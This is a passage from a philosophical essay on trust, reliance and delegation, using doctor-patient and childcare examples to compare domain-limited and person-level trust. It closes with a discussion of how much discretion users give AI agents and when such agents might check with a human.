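# Trust limited by domain: how people delegate to experts and institutions, and whether AI can be relied on in the same way

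## What trust, reliance and delegation are

Trust is an attitude that people take toward those they depend on. Someone who trusts a doctor or a bank (the trustor) expects the other party (the trustee) to be able and willing to do something, and accepts some risk that it will not happen. The philosophical literature on trust is fairly young. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier found only scattered hints of a general account of trust relationships in the history of moral philosophy, and much of the later work starts from her paper or from an objection to it. The model case is still trust between two people. Philosophers also write about trust in governments, science and robots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most would agree that these make sense as trust only if they share important features with trust between people.

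People usually trust someone to do a particular thing, or within a domain (a range of subjects or tasks), rather than completely. Philosophers dispute whether all trust is limited in this way.

A patient with high blood pressure measures it every morning on a home monitor. A cardiologist looks at the readings and adjusts her tablets, and twice a year staff she has never met carry out tests at a hospital. She relies on the monitor, the cardiologist and the hospital. *Data for sale*, a paper on sharing health data with commercial companies, defines relying on something as acting as if it will behave in a certain way, a definition that fits both people and objects. The philosopher Richard Holton holds that a person who relies on an event only has to plan on it happening, and may have doubts about whether it will. The patient may suspect that her monitor reads a little high and still work from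 its figures.

Trust requires more than reliance. On the standard view, the trustor must accept being vulnerable to the trustee and rely on both the trustee's competence and their willingness to use it.

The patient is vulnerable because a cardiologist who can adjust her medication can also adjust it badly, and she might be slow to notice. Baier thinks this kind of vulnerability is unavoidable, because nobody can look after everything they value by themselves, and anyone in a position to help with something is also in a position to damage it. Trust would not be needed if some guarantee removed the risk.

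The competence condition requires the patient to be optimistic about the cardiologist's ability only in the area where she trusts him. She can think him hopeless at everything else. Competence and willingness can fail separately. A devoted trainee may misread her heart tracing, and a highly skilled cardiologist may pick a drug because its manufacturer pays him.

Most philosophers think trusting differs from merely relying. Some, however, hold that to trust someone is just to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, whatever the reason. The philosopher Karen Jones calls these "risk-assessment views". They leave no difference between trust and reliance, because a careful shopper makes the same judgement about a blood-pressure monitor.

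### Betrayal and disappointment

Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how people may properly react when things go wrong. Someone who is trusted can betray the person who trusts them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on him without trusting him, using his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, she writes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, still less betrayed them.

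The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reproduces Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague's leftover lunch. The colleague misjudges quantities and reliably brings too much food to work, and someone else in the office eats what remains. If she brings the right amount one day, he goes hungry but has no complaint. Hawley then changes the story. The two enjoy eating together, she describes what she plans to bring tomorrow, and he says how much he is looking forward to it. If she then brings nothing, he may reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology. He is equally hungry in both cases, but in the second she has, to some extent, committed herself.

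The same distinction applies to the patient. If the sensor in her monitor drifts and she takes the wrong dose for a month, she will be upset, perhaps with the manufacturer, but on most accounts she would be wrong to think the device had betrayed her. Nguyen disagrees with this view of objects in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, arguing that a climber can genuinely trust a rope. If the patient learns that her cardiologist chose her tablets to earn a manufacturer's fee, she would be right to call it betrayal.

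This test for trust works well in central cases but less well at the edges. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to abuse their trust, hoping that doing so will make him more responsible in time. They seem to trust him, yet if he comes home with a dented door they can hardly claim betrayal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this "therapeutic trust" as an unusual form. Paul Faulkner instead splits the concept in two. His "predictive trust" is reliance together with a belief that the other person will come through, and if that person fails, the truster can only be disappointed. "Affective trust" adds the expectation that the other person ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason, so the truster can also be betrayed.

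People can also keep relying on something after they stop trusting it. In Baier's example, someone has deliberately poisoned food on a shop's shelves, and people who have nowhere else to buy food still shop there, but with suspicion and anxiety. *Too much medicine*, a paper on trust between doctors and patients, similarly observes that we may rely on a person we do not trust when there is no good alternative.

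### What trust adds to reliance

If trust is reliance plus something, the obvious question is what the something is. Three answers have had most of the attention.

In a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) cited by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, Russell Hardin argues that I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue and so have a reason of your own to take my interests into account. He calls this "encapsulating" my interests in yours. A cardiologist who wants his patients to keep coming back would have such a reason. The account suits dealings between people who know little about each other beyond what each stands to gain, which are common in ordinary life. The main objection is that a person can want a relationship to last for a bad reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who treats the women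 on his staff reasonably well only because he wants them around to daydream about. He takes account of enough of their interests to keep them, but ignores their interest in not being objectified, which he can safely do as long as they don't find out. Hardin's account seems to make him trustworthy, though the women would surely disagree. A defender could reply that Hardin speaks only of interests "in the relevant matter", so the employer might be trustworthy about wages but not about respect. This reply helps somewhat, but even his record on wages looks more like reliability than trustworthiness, since he treats the women well only as long as he wants to daydream about them.

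For Baier, to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill, rather than on their habits, their fear, or any other motive compatible with ill will. She first defines trust as accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will, or lack of goodwill. People often combine trust with other kinds of reliance. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoners out, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least while that wish costs him nothing. The account also explains betrayal, because the betrayed person discovers that the goodwill was never there or did not last.

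As a counterexample, Nguyen cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor for professionalism alone, without expecting goodwill. O'Neill's *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002) describes what such confidence could rest on. In the traditional picture, the patient knows that an oath and professional integrity bind the doctor to act in her best interests, even if the doctor finds her tiresome, and that serious failure could bring disgrace or disqualification. Baier did allow that the goodwill may be minimal, and one could stretch the word to include a cardiologist's conscientiousness toward the patient. Jones tried this in her early work but later gave it up, because goodwill in so broad a sense means only that some positive motive is present, perhaps one that has nothing to do with the trustor. Relying on someone's goodwill can also fall short of trust. A confidence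 trickster relies on his victim's goodwill to get her money, but nobody would say that he trusts her. Goodwill therefore looks unnecessary for trust in some cases and insufficient in others, and Nguyen reports that most theorists have moved away from it.

Hawley's account of trust leaves out motives. To trust someone to do something, she argues, is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet that commitment. This explains the lunch, and it also fits O'Neill's doctor, since a professional can keep a commitment to a patient he does not care for. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts*, a 2024 paper that applies Hawley's idea to diagnosis, argues that when a doctor presents herself as an expert and then informs and advises her patient, she invites trust and commits herself to doing what the patient trusts her to do. To distrust someone, on Hawley's account, is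 to believe that they have a commitment but not rely on them to meet it. An advantage of this account is that it leaves many matters on which people neither trust nor distrust each other. A patient neither trusts nor distrusts her cardiologist about her savings, for example, because he has made no commitment concerning them. It therefore matters that people judge commitments correctly, and Hawley (2015) argues in *Trust and distrust between patient and doctor* that healthy trust and healthy distrust both require a good understanding of which expectations are reasonable. The account has more difficulty with trust that nobody has negotiated. Baier insists that infants trust their parents and that no theory of trust should demand concepts an infant lacks, yet Hawley's account requires a belief about commitments, which an infant seems unlikely to have.

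Hardin, Baier and Hawley would all say that the monitor can be relied on but not trusted, because it has no interests, goodwill or commitments. The hospital is a harder case. Baier counts firms and nations among the parties people can trust, and Jones's early account includes firms and government bodies. Hawley was sceptical about extending trust to groups. *Trusting groups* (Bennett 2023), a reply to Hawley, says her main reason was that the distinction between trust and reliance, which is so important between individuals, does not carry over to groups.

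O'Neill's description of modern medicine shows why someone might share that doubt. The patient is now treated by teams of strangers in institutions whose structure she cannot see. They work under written codes, monitoring and the threat of complaints or lawsuits, which are meant to give her a better reason to trust than knowing her doctor did. On Baier's account, though, a patient who counts on the hospital's fear of being sued relies on the hospital without trusting it, though she may still trust the nurse who takes her blood.

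### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the trustor's attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of the trustee. Ideally the two go together, but often they do not. Patients trust charlatans, and a good doctor may fail to win the trust of people whom earlier doctors treated badly. O'Neill reports an old complaint about traditional medicine, whose critics said that patients trusted their doctors like small children, because they had no alternative and could not tell well-placed trust from misplaced trust. Such patients might trust an excellent doctor, but only by luck.

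Trust can be good in several ways, which need separating because luck can produce one without another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust *justified* when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and *well-grounded* when the trustee really is trustworthy. Suppose the patient has checked her cardiologist's registration and seen him treat her father well for ten years, but he has recently started drinking before clinics. Her trust is justified but not well-grounded. If she had instead picked a careful and skilled cardiologist for his pleasant voice, her trust would be well-grounded but not justified.

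On J. Adam Carter's account, an attitude of trust succeeds if and only if the trustee takes care of the thing as entrusted, much as an archer's shot succeeds only if it hits the target. A quack who guesses the right tablet may give the patient exactly what she trusted him to provide, in which case her trust succeeds even though he was not trustworthy and she had no good reason to think he was. A single good outcome is therefore weak evidence about a trustee. Whether trust has failed also depends on what exactly was entrusted. A heart attack shows that a patient's trust in her cardiologist failed if she trusted him to prevent one, which was probably expecting too much, but not if she trusted him to treat her with proper care.

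### Delegation

Delegation is the act of giving another party the authority to decide or act on one's behalf in some matter. Baier's nearest term is entrusting, which she describes as intentionally, and usually formally, handing over the care of something, with some discretion about how to look after it. Trust seldom begins with such an act. It tends to grow slowly, sometimes without either party noticing. People can delegate at will, for example by signing a form, but Baier remarks that most adults cannot accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will.

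A person can delegate without trusting. A patient who needs an operation may distrust the only surgeon within reach. She might still authorise him to operate, and to decide what needs doing while she is unconscious, because the alternative is worse. Power over the delegate can also take the place of trust. Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, discusses Hardin's example of one person holding a gun to another's head. The gunman can be almost certain of what the other person will do without trusting them. Audits and the threat of losing a licence work in the same way, though with much less force, and let people delegate tasks to others whose motives they doubt.

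Trust without delegation is at least as common. An infant trusts its mother but has no authority to give her. In another of Baier's examples, a reader who walks into lonely library stacks trusts the strangers there to leave her in peace, though she has not delegated anything to them. Our patient may trust everything the cardiologist tells her about her heart and still decide for herself whether a new tablet is worth its side effects.

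O'Neill describes the view of some sociologists of medicine that what is called patient autonomy is really a right to refuse treatment, because professionals decide which treatments to offer and the patient can only accept one or go without. If they are right, a patient who signs her own consent form still leaves the choice of options to her doctors, whether or not she trusts them with it.

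## Whether trust is always trust for something in particular

Most philosophers would consider the patient's trust in her cardiologist, which is limited to her heart, the normal form of trust. They call it three-place trust because a full statement of it specifies who trusts, who is trusted, and for what. In two-place trust, A trusts B with no particular task in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the distinction to a 1960 paper by H. J. N. Horsburgh. One-place trust is what we describe when we say that someone is a trusting person. Philosophers accept that people talk in all three ways, but they disagree about which form is basic, meaning that it explains the other two.

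The orthodox view is that trust is a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with respect to something in particular, though its defenders differ on what that something is. For Hardin it is an action, so A trusts B to do X. *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’* (Kelsall, 2022) reports Hardin's view that "A trusts B" is shorthand for many cases of this kind. For Baier it is a valued thing that A trusts B with. For Jones and Jason D'Cruz it is a domain.

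These variants differ in how much they leave open. Renewing a prescription by Friday is a single act, but lending someone a car involves trusting them in many ways. *The Topology of Communities of Trust* points out that the lender assumes, without spelling this out, that the borrower can cope with rain and perhaps snow, and won't drive when very tired or text at the wheel. Where such a domain ends is a separate problem, which Israel (2025) approaches in *Navigating Vagueness* through the idea of following rules.

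### The case for domains

In *Trust within Limits* (2018), D'Cruz argues that "X trusts Y in domain D" is the basic notion of trust. He thinks only this form explains how trust relates to belief in goodwill, to distrust and to trustworthiness. He thinks it also explains why people who trust wisely make fine distinctions about what they trust someone with.

The patient may know that her brother loves her, but she would not trust him to read her heart tracing. If trust were a response to the whole person, her confidence in his goodwill should count for more here. Trustworthiness is also limited by domain. Hardly anyone deserves trust in everything, so a patient told only that a doctor is trustworthy still has to ask in what respect. In *Trust is a two-argument function*, Messinger (2023) recommends naming the domain in everyday life, because people and organisations have strengths and weaknesses.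 Doing so guards against the halo effect, in which one good quality colours our judgement of all the others.

In *Trust and Distrust*, D'Cruz says he neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues about financial planning, though he may well trust them to teach their classes. It would be hard to record both facts in a single verdict on each colleague.

All this makes a good case that people need domains to describe their trust accurately, but a weaker case that domain trust is *basic*. Someone who thinks trust in a whole person comes first can agree that trust always has limits, and explain those limits by what the trustor knows about the other person's abilities.

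### The case for persons

Faulkner (2015), in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, reverses the orthodox order of explanation. On his view, the fundamental explanation of why A trusts B to do something is that A trusts B, or merely that A is trusting. He calls three-place trust, in which A trusts B to do something, the "contractual" form, and considers it central to our dealings with one another but not fundamental.

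*Trusting*, a Cambridge thesis, also argues that the primary object of trust is a person, and that expectations about what the person will do are only a by-product. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, even Jones objected in 2004 that the orthodox three-place analyses miss a basic kind of trust, which she calls "basal trust" and which terror often undermines. After a bombing, for example, a commuter may no longer feel safe among strangers, but it is hard to say which stranger she has stopped trusting, or what she no longer trusts that stranger to do.

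Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton (2017) compare trust with love and friendship. They remark that hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as "Antony loves Cleopatra for her __", or analyse friendship that way, and they suggest that trust might be similar (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A defender of the orthodox view can reply that trust is different, and how people speak gives some evidence for this. "I trust her, but only about tax" is an ordinary remark, while "I love her, but only about tax" would be a joke. Trust can easily be restricted to one subject, which is what we would expect if it were always about something in particular. The comparison is more convincing for trust that has developed within a love affair or a friendship, where such a restriction would sound almost as odd.

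Faulkner bases his own case on five pieces of evidence. In a 2021 reply, the philosopher Harold Noonan argued that none of the five gives a reason to abandon the orthodox order.

### A party and a hybrid

Several of Faulkner's arguments depend on his claim that three-place trust is a hybrid of action and attitude. To say that A trusts B to do something is to say that A relies on B to do it, and does so with a trusting attitude. Two-place and one-place trust, on his view, are only attitudes. If he is right, the attitude is one part of three-place trust, and it is natural to treat the attitude as more basic than the hybrid.

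Noonan objects that three-place trust can occur without reliance. Suppose a host has already bought the drinks for a party and rings her friend Tom to invite him. Before she can finish, he offers to get the drinks. She accepts because he is in a fragile state and needs to feel needed. She believes that he has committed himself and will keep the commitment because he recognises it, but her party does not depend on him. If he turns up empty-handed, she will still be disappointed in *him*. She then rings Dick, who offers to bring the cheese snacks, which she has forgotten to buy. Her attitude to Dick is the same, except that she also needs him to bring them.

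The example works, I would say, if one shares the intuition that she trusts Tom; and most people probably will.

The case also counts against Hawley's account, which makes reliance part of trust. But the host is confident in Tom because she knows him well. A supporter of Faulkner can therefore grant that trusting Tom to get the drinks is purely an attitude, and add that she has this attitude because she trusts Tom. Noonan has removed one reason for thinking that two-place trust is basic, but he has not shown that three-place trust explains it.

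### What "I trust him" means

Faulkner's first piece of evidence comes from ordinary language. A woman who has left her diary on the desk may say she trusts her brother and mean only that she trusts him not to read it. Faulkner accepts that people sometimes use the words as shorthand in this way, but he thinks they more often describe an attitude to the person. He argues that they cannot mean she trusts him to do everything, since there is always a limit to what we trust others to do. He also can find no shorter list of actions for which trusting her brother is simply trusting him to do those things. If A trusts B, he adds, there must be something A trusts B to do, but A can trust B to do one thing without trusting B more generally. He takes this as a sign that the two-place form, "A trusts B", is more fundamental than "A trusts B to do something".

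That last step is weak. A crowd in the square implies a person in the square, and not the reverse, but we wouldn't conclude from this that crowds are more fundamental than people.

Noonan replies that context supplies the missing list. When a father says he trusts his son, he means that he trusts him in a significant range of matters that affect the family's well-being, such as giving lifts. This explains many everyday remarks, but it works less well for matters that have not come up yet. Holton observed in 1994 that people who have trusted each other in various ways over time become more ready to trust each other in new ways. Any list the father could draw up today would leave out those new ways. Noonan could extend the list to whatever the father *would* trust his son to do if the question arose, but he would then have to explain why the father is so ready to trust his son with new things,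 and the obvious explanation is that he trusts his son in general.

### Distrust

Two more of the five pieces concern distrust. Faulkner trusts his car mechanic to give a fair quote but not to deliver the mail, which is no insult because delivering mail isn't the mechanic's job. Hawley had proposed that if distrust is appropriate, trust is not. Faulkner thinks three-place trust undermines connections of this sort, since it would be wrong to trust the mechanic with the mail and also wrong to distrust him. But Hawley's proposal, as Faulkner states it, only rules out trust where distrust is appropriate. It allows for cases where neither is appropriate, such as that of the mechanic and the mail.

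He also points out that English has no three-place form for distrust, since we do not say that someone "distrusts the mechanic to" do something. Noonan concedes the point about grammar and reports that a web search found no instances, but he can still describe the attitude. I may believe that the postman has a commitment to deliver my letters but doubt that he will meet it, because he is scared of the dog. D'Cruz suggests that distrust could take a domain instead of an action, so that a householder may distrust someone with the wiring but not with the plumbing. However, D'Cruz thinks distrust is harder to confine than trust.

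Faulkner also thinks that people can neither trust nor distrust someone only when the trust in question is contractual. When trust is the background to a relationship, he argues, losing it means distrusting the other person. For example, someone who stops presuming that their partner is faithful, or that their parents will leave the diary alone, now distrusts them.

This is plausible for partners, but it follows just as easily from the orthodox account. In the case of the mechanic's quote, Noonan says, the customer still believes that the mechanic has a commitment to honesty. A customer who stops believing that he will keep it then distrusts him. Lost trust also doesn't always turn into distrust. D'Cruz imagines learning that a person with a fine record of reliability never had any feasible alternative. The record then shows very little, and the sensible response may be to suspend judgement.

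Faulkner also claims that we seldom trust people *not* to do things. Trusting your partner not to have an affair would be self-defeating, he says, because it would draw attention to the fact that you don't take fidelity for granted. He cites Bernard Williams's remark that nobody is likely to find "I promise not to murder you" reassuring. Noonan calls this a terrible argument. He says he does trust his wife not to have an affair, and that the trouble would come from *announcing* that trust. Noonan is surely right, but Faulkner's argument still supports a point about intimacy, that people who trust each other deeply leave a great deal unsaid.

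### The car keys and the infant

The fourth piece of evidence is that a trustworthy person sometimes refuses to do what they are trusted to do. Suppose a man with a plan that will end badly asks for a friend's car keys, and the friend, seeing this, refuses. The man feels let down, and he would be right if being trustworthy meant doing whatever one is trusted to do, but the trustworthy thing to do was to refuse. Faulkner cites the theologian Knud Ejler Løgstrup, who held that trust demands love, not indulgence. If the man simply trusts his friend, rather than trusting the friend to hand over the keys, he expects the friend to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, and the refusal meets that expectation.

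Noonan retells the story with a wayward teenage son and his father. A father has many commitments to his son, including not giving him the means to endanger himself, even if he asks for them. The father is trustworthy if he can be relied on to meet the commitments he actually has, whatever his son expects of him. This account also covers an example of Hawley's that Faulkner uses, in which her colleagues secretly plan to buy her champagne. They would not welcome her trusting them to do it, because they want to give her a treat. They have made no commitment, so they would not be untrustworthy if they forgot.

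Noonan has the stronger argument in this exchange, but accepting it weakens the narrowest orthodox view. A commitment to keep a teenager safe may require handing over the keys on Monday and refusing them on Saturday, so it is not a commitment to perform any particular action. The example therefore fits trust in a domain much better than trust to do X.

The fifth piece builds on Baier's point about infant trust. Faulkner argues that, on the contractual view, the trustor has to imagine the perspective of the trustee, who sees that someone depends on her or recalls what she has undertaken to do. Babies can't do this, but they can have plain confidence in their mothers. Noonan replies that an infant trusts its mother by believing that she will do certain things, as a dog trusts its master to feed it. He says this trust is still three-place, but is mere reliance, like our reliance on a bookcase.

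This is the least satisfying of Noonan's five replies because it rejects Baier's starting point, that infants really do trust. Anyone who accepts that infants trust will side with Faulkner here. But the earliest form of trust need not be basic to every form that develops later. A baby's confidence in his mother may come first without being a component of an adult's trust in a surgeon they met this morning.

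### Trusting someone in a role

Kelsall thinks both sides overlook the relationship in which trust takes place. For example, John tells Charlie a secret, and Charlie keeps it, but only because John is rich and well connected. Charlie has done what John trusted him to do, yet John is deeply hurt when he finds out why. Kelsall explains that John trusted Charlie to keep the secret *as a friend*, and friends are supposed to act from goodwill. By contrast, when a Christian who has vowed to help a beggar does so from religious duty, without any warmth towards him, her motive gives him no cause for complaint, because he trusts her as a Christian.

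The full formula is therefore "x trusts y to do something, as a such-and-such". The task determines what ability the trustee needs, and the role determines what motive, if any, they need. This helps with the dispute between Baier and Hawley in the previous section, because trusting someone as a friend can require goodwill, while trusting someone as a doctor may not.

Kelsall accepts that trusting someone as a friend may just be shorthand for trusting them to do a number of things for the right reasons. He argues that the role shapes what the trustor expects in each task, whichever form of trust is basic. He also claims that every case of three-place trust involves a role, even between anonymous players in a laboratory game, who relate to each other as strangers. But if "stranger" is a role, it is hard to see what could count against the claim. The idea is more useful where the role carries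 real expectations, as a doctor's does.

### A spouse, a locum and a family doctor

Suppose the patient falls ill abroad and someone has to decide whether to fly her home. She trusts her husband to decide, although the question has never come up before. She would probably find it odd to be asked what she trusts him for. She would not let him adjust her heart tablets or, perhaps, cut her hair, but these limits reflect his skills and do not make her trust him any less. Trusting him in the domain of married life would be almost the same as trusting him as a whole person, because that domain includes nearly everything except specialist skills. Kelsall's point also applies. If she learned that he had been faithful only because a divorce would cost him the house, she would feel betrayed, even though he had done everything she might have said she trusted him to do.

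At the other extreme is the locum, a doctor who stands in while the regular one is away. The patient has never met him and will not see him again. She trusts him to check her blood pressure and renew her prescription, but has no opinion of him as a person. Even a thoroughly suspicious patient may trust a locum because he is a doctor and the practice has brought him in, so Faulkner could not always explain such trust by saying that the patient is a trusting person. In this case, the patient seems to trust the doctor only in a domain or a role.

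Trust in a long-standing family doctor is harder to classify. At first she was in the locum's position, and the patient trusted her about coughs and rashes. Thirty years later, the patient also asks her whether the cardiologist is any good and whether it is time to move the patient's mother into a home. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the orthodox view is that three-place trust leads to two-place trust over time. That fits this history well, but three-place trust may no longer explain the patient's trust. If the doctor now recommends an unfamiliar drug, the patient may accept it because she trusts the doctor herself, much as Faulkner says. The trust in the person that grew out of trust in particular matters now supports trust on new ones.

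These three cases make it doubtful that the same form of trust is basic in every case. Faulkner's ordering of the forms fits the marriage, D'Cruz's fits the locum, and trust in the family doctor seems to have shifted from one ordering to the other.

### What the dispute means for experts

If trust in a whole person is basic, trust limited to a domain is a lesser relation, closer to a contract. A patient who trusts her cardiologist only about her heart would lack the general presumption of his goodwill, and the readiness to trust him in matters neither of them has thought about, that she has with her husband or her old family doctor. It would be natural to ask why her trust stops at her heart. If domain trust is basic, nothing is missing, and trusting him about anything else, such as her savings, would need its own reason.

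The thinner relation may be enough for many dealings with experts. The forum post *Local Trust* uses the Weather Service as an example. You should probably rely on its forecasts when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but if it began to forecast share prices ten years ahead, you should probably ignore those forecasts. You don't need faith in the Weather Service as a whole to use it well. A heart patient has more at stake, and she may want her cardiologist to care whether she lives. But she can get sound treatment from a man she would never trust as a friend, provided he is competent in cardiology and meets the commitments that come with practising it.

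## What is entrusted when instructions run out

A cardiologist trusted with a patient's heart has a fairly clear domain until something happens that neither of them foresaw. No patient could tell him in advance what to do about every shortage, side effect or emergency, so he has to decide some things himself. A trustee's freedom to choose how to carry out a trust is called discretion. Baier thought trust normally involves some discretion, and that normal people can pick up the cues that mark its limits. She mostly left open how they do this and who is right when two people read the cues differently.

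Israel approaches the problem through one case. You leave your three-year-old son with a close friend, Mel, during an urgent business trip. He needs exact doses of a medicine, and you tell Mel how much to give him each day. Soon after you leave, the medicine becomes scarce, and Mel finds she has only half of what he will need. She can't reach you or the doctor. She could give him half a dose each day until you return, or full doses until the medicine runs out. She could also decide that your instructions no longer apply and stop the medicine.

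Stopping would break your trust. Israel contrasts this with a friend's failure to buy concert tickets that have sold out. The friend has not let you down, because the task had become impossible. Mel's task, as you described it, has become impossible too, yet she still has to look after the boy, so you must have trusted her with more than your instructions. She also may not toss a coin between half doses and full ones, because you trusted her to choose well.

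### A longer list

Perhaps the instructions stated only some of the things you trust Mel to do. If you trust her to give injections, you also trust her to avoid air bubbles, to call an ambulance if the boy reacts badly, and to act sensibly if the medicine runs out. Israel objects that people do not experience trust as a long list of separate commitments. This objection is not very strong, because people can expect things they have never thought about, as most parents expect a babysitter not to sell the furniture.

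His better objection is that the list would have to cover everything that might happen, and would sometimes have to count quite different or even contrary actions as keeping the same trust. A defender could add conditional entries, such as "if the medicine runs short, try another pharmacy", but would never finish adding them. A catch-all entry does not help either, as Shemmer (2025) shows in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*. Limor asks Deedee to deliver a parcel, and to bring it back if for any reason she can't. On the way, Deedee discovers that someone has attached a time bomb to it, and she has just enough time to get it back to Limor. "Act sensibly" would cover both the bomb and the shortage, but it hardly belongs on a list of actions, since it leaves Mel to work out which action is sensible.

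The list could instead have a single general entry, "look after the boy's health". Israel replies with a case in which Mel has been reading about alternative medicine and treats the boy with homeopathic drops. Even if the drops worked, and she did look after his health, she would have violated your trust.

### A domain

D'Cruz's version of three-place trust, in which one person trusts another in a domain, handles surprises better because it allows for actions that neither party has thought of, provided they belong to the same area and call on the same skills. But in *Negotiating Domains of Trust* (2024), Elizabeth Stewart argues that an overly narrow domain can make trust impossible to satisfy, while an overly wide one leaves the trustor open to exploitation. If you trust Mel only to give the prescribed dose every day, the shortage guarantees that she will fail. If you trust her with everything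 that concerns your son, she might feel free to change his school. Stewart also thinks some mismatch between laypeople and professionals is unavoidable because, for example, a dentist's patient does not know exactly what a dentist's job includes.

Israel grants that domains allow for discretion and vagueness, but objects that they do not help Mel decide. He takes a domain to be the set of actions the trustor expects in some area, so Mel would need the same endless list as before to find out whether half doses belong to it. Israel also objects that if the trustor's expectations alone fix the domain, the trustee can accept or decline it but cannot help shape it.

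Both complaints depend on his definition. Someone who favours domains could reply that a domain is a subject, such as the boy's medical care, and that the two parties settle its borders together. Stewart herself recommends that they discuss it, as Israel acknowledges, so it is odd to object that her kind of view gives the trustee no say. The homeopathic drops are a problem for this reply, though, because they belong to the boy's medical care just as much as the prescribed medicine does. Mel knows from the domain what she may decide about, but she also needs a standard for deciding well.

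### The rules of the relationship

Israel's own proposal is meant to supply that standard. To trust someone, he argues, is to rely on them to follow the rules that make your relationship with them the kind of relationship it is. He compares these to the rules of chess, without which moving the pieces would not be chess. These general rules forbid some conduct and guide the rest without listing particular actions. Law and professional codes supply many of the rules for professionals, but friends mostly work out their own from what their society expects of friends.

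You and Mel are friends, and for the length of your trip you are also parent and caregiver, so the rules of both relationships apply to her. While there is enough medicine, she follows them by giving the prescribed dose. Israel suggests that in a shortage they might require her to give full doses until the supply runs out, then watch the boy's condition and try to find more. Because she is your friend, she may have to go further out of her way to find it than a paid carer would. She may also have to take him to hospital with complications that a professional carer would be expected to deal with, since she is an amateur.

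On this account, the rules depend on the relationship you and Mel actually have, not on what either of you thinks the rules are. The account also explains, more easily than a list of actions does, why people react differently to different failures. Suppose half doses would do the boy no more good than none. If Mel stops the medicine altogether, you may justifiably feel betrayed. If she gives him half doses, he is no better off, but you should feel only disappointed, because she tried to meet her responsibility and misjudged it.

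Yet the rules do not help Mel much more than a domain would. If she follows the rule "Care for him as a good friend would", she must still choose between half doses and full ones, and she most needs to know whether half a dose works. Israel accepts that some vagueness remains, and he attributes it to the gap between what a relationship is and what each party takes it to be. Two people who have been together for a couple of weeks, and have never discussed whether they are exclusive, may trust each other without knowing how far that trust extends. He recommends talking and, above all, practice, because people learn to apply rules in new situations by taking part in relationships and being corrected by others.

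This is sensible advice, but people could learn the limits of a domain in the same way. Israel's objection that domains give trustees no practical way to settle hard cases therefore applies almost as strongly to his own rules. His account is stronger on the trustee's part in setting the terms, and on betrayal.

Shemmer gives Mel a more definite question to ask. When the instructions do not cover the circumstances, a trustworthy person does what the trustor, in pursuit of their original aim, would have wanted had they thought about those circumstances. Shemmer prefers this to doing whatever is best for the trustor. In one example, Limor is isolating with Covid and asks Deedee for yogurt with 3% fat, but Deedee finds only fat-free and 5%. She knows Limor would rather have the 5%, but buys the fat-free because it is healthier. Shemmer thinks a trustworthy friend would not do this, even if Deedee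 is right about the health benefits.

The test has a limit that keeps trustees from having to do too much. If Limor sends Deedee three miles with a parcel and the address turns out to be 40 miles away, Deedee may refuse if she would have had reason to refuse the longer trip when Limor first asked. In Mel's case, the test rules out homeopathic drops, unless you believe in them. It is less helpful about the dose, because you would have wanted whatever was best for your son, and without a doctor Mel may not know what that is. She could be entirely trustworthy, by Shemmer's standard or Israel's, and still choose the wrong dose.

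### Vague instructions to AI agents

Many people now give AI agents much shorter instructions than Mel's. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out by editing files, running code or sending messages. A user might write only "fix this code". *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent then interprets the request, chooses the steps and decides how to report them. The user has given the agent a great deal of discretion, perhaps without meaning to.

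How much to hand over depends partly on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists eleven features of tasks that matter for delegation, including complexity, cost and the harm a failure would do. Of the eleven, verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity bear most directly on discretion.

Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the result. Software can check a formal proof, so it hardly matters who or what produced it. Open-ended research is much harder to check, so the person delegating it needs either a highly trusted delegate or a lot of expensive supervision.

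Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo a task's effects. A user can delete a draft email but cannot take back an email that a customer has read. Tomašev and colleagues would let the system automatically reassign a reversible task that fails, but would have it stop at once or call in a human if the failed task is irreversible and critical.

Subjectivity is the extent to which success depends on preference rather than fact. Someone who wants a "compelling" logo will probably have to react to several attempts, because they can't describe in advance what they would like.

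By these measures, the choice of dose is a poor one to delegate to anyone. It is not very subjective, but Mel has no quick way to check her answer, and nobody can go back and give the boy the doses he missed. She makes the choice only because she cannot reach anyone better placed.

Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", a rule that a system should delegate a piece of work only if someone can check the outcome precisely. If nobody can, the system should split the work into smaller pieces until each one matches an available check, such as an automated test. This suits a good deal of programming, but splitting may not always produce pieces that someone can check. A client can confirm that a logo has the right colours and file size and still not know whether it is compelling.

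The proposal also covers cases where an agent's instructions run out. It borrows the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Tomašev and colleagues say that in current AI systems this zone covers any request that does not seriously violate the safety rules. They want agents to recognise requests that are permissible but ambiguous in context, and to query them or ask a human. Mel would have rung you if she could, and an agent can often reach its user. Asking will therefore frequently be the best way for an agent to use its discretion, but an agent that asked about everything would save no work.

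### Permissions and purposes

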